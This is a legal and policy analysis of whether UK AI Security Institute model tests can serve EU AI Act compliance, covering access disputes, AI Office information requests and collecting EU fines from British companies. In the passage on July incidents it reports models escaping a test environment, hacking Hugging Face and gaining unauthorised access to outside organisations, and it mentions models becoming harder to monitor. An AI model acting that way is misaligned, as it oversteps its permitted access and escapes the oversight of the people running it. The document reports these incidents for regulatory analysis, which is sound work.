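The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said AISI has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). In a typical test, a developer gives AISI access to a model before release. AISI's staff measure how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, how well it acts without supervision, and how easily they can get around its safeguards. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release.

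The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. These documents describe cooperation in general terms and give AISI no enforceable right to access models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

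Pinsent Masons report that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved AISI's parent department and moved responsibility for AI to the Cabinet Office. In late November, the AISI web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described AISI as a research organisation within the old department. The move changes nothing for EU purposes, because AISI is part of a foreign government either way.

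### Evaluation under Article 55

Under Recital 114, a provider may carry out the model evaluation required by Article 55(1)(a) through internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, so the Act allows external testing but doesn't require it. If AISI's biologists test whether a model helps with weapons, the provider can use that work in its evaluation as it could a contractor's.

The provider remains responsible for whatever AISI didn't test. AISI chooses its subjects with British national security in mind, while Article 55 concerns systemic risks at Union level. The overlap is large, since a model that could help attack a hospital in Leeds could help attack one in Lyon. But it isn't complete. The Code lists four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

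- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

AISI's published work is strongest on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It has also studied political persuasion, mostly as research and less as a check on particular models before release. A provider that relied on AISI alone would probably have a gap in its testing for political persuasion, and the provider couldn't require AISI to do that testing.

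Practical difficulties remain even where the subjects match. AISI may test an early version of a model, and if the developer trains it further before release, the results become less informative about the version European users get. AISI also keeps some test questions secret, partly so that developers can't train on them and partly because the questions could be dangerous. The provider may then have only a summary to put in its file, which makes it hard to show the AI Office that the test was sound.

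AISI's software may be more useful for EU compliance than its test results. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the US. A provider can run Inspect on the final version of its model without AISI's involvement. Using a widely used tool would help the provider argue that its tests were standardised and state of the art, as Article 55 requires, but wouldn't guarantee that it had chosen the right tests.

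### External evaluators under the Code

The Code goes further than the Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience of evaluating models and appropriate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

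AISI comfortably meets these criteria for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. The Code doesn't require an evaluator to be private, European or accredited, so a foreign public body can qualify. The signatory must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their test runs without express permission, which helps AISI keep its test questions secret.

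AISI's independence is a little less straightforward. It is publicly funded and doesn't take instructions from developers, but the British government wants those developers to invest in the UK, and OpenAI has pledged money to a research fund that AISI runs. The AI Office could ask about both. Neither seems enough to disqualify AISI, since a commercial evaluator paid by the developer has a more direct financial interest.

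A signatory doesn't need external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through an adequate risk assessment. This exception helps with smaller or derivative models, but it will rarely cover a laboratory's most capable new model, because the earlier model must be at least as capable. The second is when the signatory couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

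AISI decides which models it tests, so it might refuse a request from a smaller British developer. That refusal would not be enough for the second exception. The developer would still have to look for another evaluator, such as the American non-profit METR or the London firm Apollo Research.

The company that has the duty under EU law may also differ from the one whose model AISI tests. AISI deals with Google DeepMind in London over Gemini, while Google says Google Ireland is the provider. Google Ireland could use the results only if its sister company shared them and AISI's terms allowed that. The group can settle this by contract, but should do so before the test.

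### How the AI Office may treat a result

A provider can give the AI Office an AISI report as evidence. Under the Code, signatories send the AI Office a safety document called a model report around release. It must include any available reports from external evaluators such as AISI, as far as confidentiality allows, and either explain the choice of evaluator or justify not having one. The AI Office asked companies about external evaluation in August 2026.

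The AI Office can't simply ignore such a report. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that when an EU institution has discretion over a technical question, it must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially. The Commission had relied on experts who lacked the necessary technical knowledge when it refused to let a university import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Court declared the decision invalid. A provider could make the same complaint if the AI Office dismissed its cyber tests without competent review.

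But the AI Office may examine the report and disagree. Chapter V does not give foreign tests the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings, and AISI doesn't issue safety certificates. When the government founded AISI, it said the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions, so a developer that presented an AISI test as official approval would be overstating what the test means.

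Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It may demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. An earlier AISI test doesn't prevent this. At most, a thorough test makes it harder for the Commission to say that its information is insufficient.

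The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have the necessary expertise, be independent of AI providers and work objectively, but Article 92 doesn't require them to be EU nationals. AISI's specialists could in theory do the work under contract, if the British government agreed. The result would count as the Commission's own evaluation because the Commission had commissioned it, unlike a report that a developer had obtained from AISI and handed over.

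A British company might object to a demand for source code by citing the UK–EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement of 2020, which generally stops each side from requiring access to source code owned by the other side's companies. The objection is weak because the agreement has exceptions, including one for regulators protecting the public online, and companies can't invoke it directly in the EU's courts. The objection also wouldn't stop testing through an API.

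A bad result would probably influence EU regulators more than a good one. If AISI published evidence that a model gave serious help to attackers, the scientific panel could use it in an alert and the Commission could open its own evaluation. A provider that knew of the result and released the model unchanged would struggle to show that it had mitigated the risk.

### The duties that AISI's tests don't reach

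Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Test results help with this, but the provider must also consider how people will use the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and put safeguards in place. AISI can test whether a safeguard works and supply general evidence. For example, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reported AISI's finding that, from late 2024 onwards, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling about every five months. The Code calls for signatories to gather this kind of information, on trends as well as on their own models, but the provider still decides what to do with it.

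The provider alone is responsible for reporting incidents. Under Article 55(1)(c), it must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without undue delay. The Code's deadlines for the first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. These deadlines still apply if the provider has told AISI about the incident.

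AISI's testing could itself cause an incident. In September, Narayan told Parliament that AISI and other organisations had reported cases over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators hadn't intended. If an agent under test in London caused serious harm, the model's provider would have to consider whether it must report the harm to the AI Office, even though AISI was running the agent.

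AISI's tests don't meet the security duty in Article 55(1)(d) either. A test of whether a model can write malicious code doesn't show whether a thief could steal the model's weights. To find that out, AISI would have to inspect the provider's defences, and the provider would still have to maintain them.

The duty to notify depends on a model's training compute and capabilities, and a provider can meet it only by notifying the Commission. AISI's tests don't help with the copyright policy or the summary of training data, because they examine what a model does, not which works the developer copied. They can't replace an authorised representative either. They do help partly with the technical file, which for a model with systemic risk must describe the evaluation results and any external adversarial testing. A provider that used AISI should record that in the file, but AISI doesn't certify the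 rest of it.

### No mutual recognition

Countries can agree to accept each other's tests. An annex to the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, for example, lets the UK and the EU rely on each other's inspections of medicine manufacturing sites. Britain asked for wider recognition of its product testing bodies during the negotiations, but the EU refused. The agreement has no annex on AI. Its digital trade chapter provides for the two sides to exchange information on regulation, including of emerging technologies, but not to accept each other's test results.

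Article 39 of the AI Act would not make AISI's tests of Gemini count under EU law. It allows testing bodies in a third country to do the work of the EU's notified bodies, which assess certain products before sale, if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. Notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, so an agreement could help a British laboratory that checks medical devices. They have no role under Chapter V, which covers models like Gemini and doesn't require a certificate before release.

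The AI Office and AISI work together in the international network of public AI institutes, which was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint testing exercises and compared methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. The network is voluntary, and none of its members has agreed to treat another's result as legally sufficient. The AI Office also signed a cooperation arrangement on AI safety with Singapore in 2024, so it can make such agreements with governments outside the EU. A similar arrangement with the UK could make joint tests easier, but an administrative agreement can't change Article 55.

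Joint work could still matter in practice, because AI Office staff would find it awkward to reject a test method their office had helped design. A British developer can reasonably hope for this informal credit, but it shouldn't base a compliance plan on it.

### Whether AISI may share results with Brussels

The simplest way for an AISI result to reach the AI Office is for the provider to send it. If AISI wants to send it directly, it needs to consider the terms of its access. Under English law, a public body that receives information in confidence generally needs the owner's consent, a legal power or a sufficiently strong public interest to pass it on. No statute gives AISI such a power for model tests. A developer that wants AISI to share information with the AI Office should therefore give its consent in the testing agreement.

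The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in autumn 2026, has its own rules on sharing information. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government planned to limit international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Those rules concern information under the bill, so they don't allow AISI to send the results of a voluntary test to the EU.

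Confidentiality gives the developer less protection if the Commission asks it directly. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over any information necessary to assess compliance, and a private promise to AISI is unlikely to justify a refusal. The case would be harder if the British government had classified the result and the Official Secrets Act forbade disclosure, because the developer would then face a real conflict between British and EU law, which the companies in *Gencor* couldn't show. The AI Office would probably avoid this conflict by running its own test under Article 92.

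Article 78(5) also lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of third countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI may not qualify, because it isn't a regulator. The term could arguably be read broadly to cover any public body with an oversight function, but a cautious Commission lawyer would probably look for another British authority to sign.

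### Access in September 2026

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed AISI before. Anthropic gave the model only to American vetting organisations, and limited the release to some US organisations while it worked with the US government on wider access. AISI still tested OpenAI's Astra model that same week, and the Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

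On the facts Jones reports, the missing test didn't put Anthropic in breach of Chapter V. Releasing a model only to American organisations doesn't by itself place it on the EU market. If Anthropic later offered Mythos 5.1 in Europe, it would need evidence from external evaluators to keep its commitments under the Code, unless an exception applied. Either American or British evaluators could supply that evidence, provided they met the same criteria.

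Later that month the US government intervened more broadly. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

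AISI regained access to models before release after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the laboratories and Washington to "retain" this access, although Britain had just lost and regained it. By then, AISI was testing several new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A 17-day interruption is long enough to upset a compliance plan. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, and 17 calendar days uses up about 12 of them. A company relying on AISI as its only outside tester would have had to postpone its European release, find another evaluator quickly, or explain to the AI Office why it had none. The Code's exception for a failed search fits this case badly, because the company would have found a qualified evaluator and then withheld the model at a government's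 request, while other evaluators were still available.

Being based in London gives a developer limited protection against this. Google DeepMind's American parent could receive the same request that OpenAI and Anthropic did. An independent British developer would be less exposed, though it might still depend on American chips or cloud services. Either would be wise to arrange a second evaluator in advance.

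The EU also had to negotiate for access. AFP reported on 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had obtained Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had released the model only to approved partners since June. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

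ENISA obtained Mythos 5, not the newer Mythos 5.1 that AISI had just been denied. ENISA's test was not an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and ENISA is separate from the AI Office, which has the legal power to demand access.

The Commission had held that power for five weeks by then, but it may not have applied to Mythos 5. Chapter V covers models on the EU market, and a limited release counts only if any of the approved partners received the model there. If none did, the Commission had to rely on the provider's cooperation, much as the British government did. For a model on general sale in Europe, a provider that refuses the AI Office risks a fine, while one that refuses AISI risks bad publicity and worse relations with ministers.

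### What British law may add

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers later said they would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding, and they also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. That plan lapsed without a government bill, and in November 2026 the committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

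The government has since turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. On 12 October, Narayan said that ministers were considering how to use the bill to improve the reporting of near misses and the investigation of AI incidents. A week later, according to Telecompaper, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring.

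Smith describes a much broader power. On her reading, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that don't comply. The bill would cover these companies as critical suppliers, so if an energy company or data centre used a model, or built something on an open-weight one, it could cover the model's developer even if the developer had no office in Britain.

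The two accounts can both be right, since governments often take wide powers for a narrow stated purpose. Smith wrote to oppose the clause, and she describes how far it might stretch rather than how ministers would use it. The route through critical suppliers is also limited. Under the bill as the government introduced it in 2025, a regulator could designate a supplier only if disruption to its supply could seriously affect an essential service and, through it, the economy or society. A developer whose model nobody uses in essential services would be hard to designate under that test, however dangerous the model was. If a power company had downloaded a model's open weights without a contract, the developer would have a good argument that it supplied nothing to that company directly.

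The clause was not yet law in mid-November. On 16 November, Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote on the bill was due eight days later. The House of Lords had defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers, neither of which concerns model testing. After the bill passes, the government intends to consult industry and make secondary legislation, so the amendment would take time to produce detailed duties for developers.

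The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants British law to be closer to Chapter V. Its report, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, evidence before release, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. EU law already has some version of each of these measures for models with systemic risk, although it leaves much of the independent testing to the voluntary Code. The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Its recommendations don't bind the government, which normally replies to such reports within two months.

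The committee acknowledges that firms based in the US and China develop most of the most advanced models, and it regards those firms as outside the UK's jurisdiction. This is too pessimistic about the law, because the UK could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, as the EU does. The committee's view is fairer as a description of enforcement. If the UK government demanded a model before release and the US government forbade the company to hand it over, AISI would not get the model, even if a British statute entitled it to one.

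Jones reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a separate private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and even if this one passed, it wouldn't make AISI tests any more valid under EU law.

### Whether statutory testing would change the EU answer

If Parliament made AISI's tests compulsory, Article 55 would still require the provider to evaluate its model, and the AI Office could still disagree with the result. The Code's criteria for external evaluators don't depend on whether a test is compulsory, so a statutory test could count towards the commitment, as a voluntary one can now, if the evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access.

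If testing were compulsory, a developer could plan its European release around a test it knew would happen, at least if no other government interfered. Parliament could also give AISI an explicit power to share results with the AI Office and could set a standard format for its reports. If Parliament made AISI a regulator, the Commission could more easily share confidential information with it under Article 78(5). But companies that now discuss weaknesses openly with AISI's researchers might become more guarded if the institute could punish them.

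A British test could replace an EU one only if the EU changed its own rules or made a binding agreement allowing this. A revised Code could partly achieve this by naming AISI as an acceptable evaluator. Britain could ask for more in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The committee is already collecting evidence on what the UK could do to secure a global convention on AI safety that year. Mutual recognition of model tests would be a sensible item for that agenda, but the EU would first want to know that AISI could get access to the models.

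## The first information requests, and enforcing EU decisions in Britain

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to model providers. By early December the Commission had fined nobody under Chapter V, and no published report had named a British recipient of a request. If the Commission fined a London company, English courts would almost certainly refuse to help collect the fine, so the EU would have to rely on what the company owned, earned or hoped to sell in Europe.

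### What the AI Office asked

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, is the main practitioner account of the requests. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that sells representative services to model providers, and so has seen the process first-hand but also benefits when providers worry about it. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

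The Commission asked some of the most advanced AI developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models, and how they protect the buildings and hardware. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

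The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. It didn't write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some.

The word "simple" probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer a simple request without penalty, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Only a formal decision compels a reply. Euractiv describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request and the company then risks a fine for not answering. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the Commission could fine a British company that ignored the first letter.

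### Who received the letters

The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without identifying the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A spokesman said the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). In an October interview, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

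"Europe" could include Britain, so a recipient may be British. Google didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it, and a letter about Gemini would presumably have gone to Google Ireland anyway. Stability AI's best-known models came out before August 2025 and don't need a training summary until August 2027, so the company is a less obvious target for the copyright questions unless it has released a general-purpose model since.

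### From questions to a possible investigation

Two incidents in July made the safety questions urgent. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

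The AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear when each company received its first request. Some reports say October, but Virkkunen's description of the requests that month (security, external evaluation and monitoring) closely matches what she had told Euractiv in August, so the requests reported in October were probably the August letters.

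A second round followed in November. The Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Regnier told reporters on 25 November that both companies had answered both requests, but he refused to give the number of incidents (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

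Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would quickly have to deal with Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release from the Act. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and pointed out that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

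The official's argument is a weak reading of Chapter V, which applies when a provider places a model on the market, because breaking into a company that serves Europeans does not supply them with a model. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that a model involved was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because the exclusion would then no longer cover it. One of the OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The case therefore depends largely on which versions were available in the EU and when, which Cornelißen reports the Commission declined to discuss. A London laboratory whose model escaped during a test could also invoke the exclusion, but its case would be weak if it had already released the model.

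### How many people do this work

According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan counts 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July, and 黃 reports that the EU added a 38-person enforcement team on 31 July. These counts may overlap. A recruitment drive for 40 contract staff would bring the whole office to about 165, according to Forkast.

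That is a small staff for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Britain's AISI, which can't compel anyone to hand over a model, has more than 100 technical specialists.

A small office has to choose its cases, and a British company with one mid-sized model is unlikely to be high on the list for a full evaluation. Sending a letter to request information takes much less work, and tip-offs could move a company up the list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a separate channel for downstream providers that want to report the company whose model they use. An engineer in London could use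 the first, and a software firm in Lyon that never received the model's documentation could use the second.

### The powers, from a letter to a fine

When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

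The Commission can do most of its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 remotely. Larkfield, the invented London company, could give the AI Office an API key so that officials could run the tests from Brussels. Forkast lists inspections of premises among the AI Office's tools, but Articles 91 to 93 don't give it that power over model providers. The power probably belongs to the office's separate supervision of AI systems, and EU officials couldn't use it in London without British consent.

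Article 93 contains the orders, although it calls them requests. The Commission can require a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a training summary or appointing a representative
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

A provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is likely to be the most attractive option for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe.

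The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting it back from users or disabling it. For a model behind an API, the two are much the same in practice, since the provider switches off access for EU customers. The provider of an open-weight model can withdraw it by ending the official download, but can't recall the copies already on other people's machines.

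Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access to the model, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It can therefore fine a company for not answering a request even if the company's model fully complies. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the cap as the higher of €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and before imposing a fine the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

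Smaller companies don't get a lower cap under Article 101. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, limits small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, but that rule applies only to Article 99 fines. Article 101's percentage and fixed sum are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so below that level the cap is always €15 million. If Larkfield had a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine would be 150% of its annual revenue, whereas Article 99's rule would have limited it to €300,000.

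In practice a fine of that size is unlikely, because Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate, and a court would probably reduce one that bankrupted a start-up over missing paperwork. But a small company can argue proportionality only after the Commission has proposed a figure, whereas the rule in Article 99 would have let it work out its maximum fine in advance.

### The authorised representative

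Under Article 54, most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative, which gives the EU someone to deal with on its own territory. The representative can be a specialist firm, a law firm or a subsidiary.

The representative must check the provider's compliance, including with Article 55 if the model has systemic risk, so the written mandate has to give the representative real access. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that this can require a wide range of internal documents. A representative that only provided an address and forwarded mail couldn't carry out these checks.

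The representative keeps the provider's contact details and the technical file for ten years. It must supply evidence of compliance if the AI Office makes a reasoned request, and cooperate in any action over the model, including when someone else has built the model into a system. Once the file is in Dublin, officials can read it without going through a British court or getting a reply from the provider.

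The mandate can't remove the representative's duty to resign and alert the AI Office if the provider appears to be breaking the rules. The representative has a reason to be lenient because the provider pays it, but it also has other clients and a reputation with the AI Office to protect. A provider whose representative has resigned must find another to remain compliant, and any careful replacement will ask why the last one resigned. Article 54 doesn't settle whether the former representative must keep its copy of the file for the rest of the ten years.

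A provider that appoints no representative is in breach from the day it releases the model. The Commission can require it to appoint one under Article 93, can restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose a fine. Friedl cites Article 99 for the fine and says representatives may be fined too. Friedl is right about high-risk AI systems, but the relevant part of Article 99 refers only to representatives of those systems' providers. Fines over general-purpose models come under Article 101, which mentions only providers, so the Commission probably can't fine a model provider's representative.

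The Commission can get documents through the representative, but it can't make the representative pay the provider's fine, because nothing in Article 54 transfers the debt. The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion about data protection in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), when it held that a claimant couldn't sue a GDPR representative for the foreign company's own breaches.

### A fine on a company with no EU assets

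Suppose Larkfield sells API access to customers in Berlin, has no representative and ignores two requests for information. The Commission fines it €2 million. Larkfield has no office, bank account or equipment in the EU.

Collecting the fine within the EU would be straightforward. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes Commission decisions that impose a payment on companies enforceable. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic, and the Commission can then use that country's ordinary debt collection procedures. Larkfield would usually have two months to challenge the fine in the General Court, but a challenge wouldn't suspend payment unless the court ordered it.

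Article 299 no longer applies in Britain. Before Brexit, the Commission could register a fining decision in the High Court under a 1972 order and enforce it like a British judgment. The Withdrawal Agreement preserved that route for some older cases, but not for fines under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

The Commission would therefore have to sue Larkfield in London. But under an old rule, English courts don't enforce the penal, revenue or other public laws of foreign states, either directly or through a claim presented as something else. This is because collecting a penalty is an exercise of government power, and one government has no right to exercise its power on another's territory. A court that collected the money would be acting on the foreign government's behalf.

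In *Huntington v Attrill* (1893), the Privy Council explained that a claim is penal if it is brought on the state's behalf to punish a breach of public law, whatever the foreign law calls it. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords refused to let the Indian government recover tax from a British company in liquidation that had done business in India. *United States v Inkley* (1989) is closer still to Larkfield's case. The American government had obtained a civil judgment in Florida against a British man who had broken bail by not returning for trial. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because the purpose of the bail bond was to enforce American criminal law.

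The English rule covers public law outside the criminal courts as well as criminal law, and a regulator's fine for breaking a regulation clearly falls within it. The Commission therefore couldn't avoid the rule by arguing that its fine is administrative and not criminal, as EU law says of competition fines. A Court of Justice judgment upholding the fine wouldn't help either, because it would still be a judgment for a penalty.

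The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which took effect for the UK on 1 July 2025, doesn't cover Commission decisions. The EU is also a party, and the convention makes many judgments from one side enforceable on the other. But it applies only to court judgments in civil and commercial matters and expressly excludes administrative ones, and the Commission isn't a court. The convention could still help some private creditors in the EU, such as a customer in Berlin who won a contract claim against Larkfield over a withdrawn model.

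Britain and the EU could agree to collect each other's regulatory fines. A protocol to the Trade and Cooperation Agreement already lets each side ask the other to recover unpaid VAT, customs duties and excise. No such arrangement exists for fines under the AI Act, and Parliament would have to legislate before British courts could enforce them.

### Clearview AI

The best evidence of what happens to such fines comes from data protection. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, collected billions of photographs from the internet, including pictures of Europeans, and sold police forces and other agencies a tool for searching them.

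| Authority | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

These fines add up to €95.7 million, and none of the authorities has announced collecting any of the money. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. The Italian authority had also ordered the company to appoint a representative in the EU, but that duty achieves little against a company that has decided to ignore the regulator. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, partly because the fines had had so little effect.

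Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies and their contractors. On 7 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that a private company isn't exempt from British data protection law just because its customers are foreign governments, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

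The ruling confirms that Britain's Information Commissioner has authority over a company with no presence in the UK, but it doesn't give the Commissioner a way to collect a fine. American courts, like British ones, generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so the Commissioner would have the same trouble collecting in the US that the European Commission would have in the UK.

However, Clearview differs from a model developer in a way that favours the EU. The GDPR applied to Clearview because it had collected Europeans' photographs, but the company had no EU sales for a regulator to interrupt. Chapter V applies only to a provider whose model is on the EU market, so a company within its scope will usually have customers and revenue there.

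### What works without a British court

Larkfield does have some assets in the EU, because its customers in Berlin owe it money on unpaid invoices. A creditor with an enforceable claim can ask a German court to order those customers to pay the creditor instead. If Larkfield takes card payments through a company in Dublin or Amsterdam, the creditor may also be able to attach the balance held there. The Commission could collect €2 million this way if Larkfield's European sales were large enough. Larkfield could leave the EU market to avoid the fine, but it would lose those sales.

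A subsidiary in the EU makes a fine easier to collect, though not automatically. The subsidiary is a separate legal person, so the Commission can't simply take its property to cover the parent's debt. The Commission can pursue the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any money the subsidiary owes the parent. If the subsidiary is itself the provider, the Commission can enforce the fine directly against it. Google says Google Ireland is the provider of Gemini, for example, which would let the Commission enforce a fine against it in Dublin.

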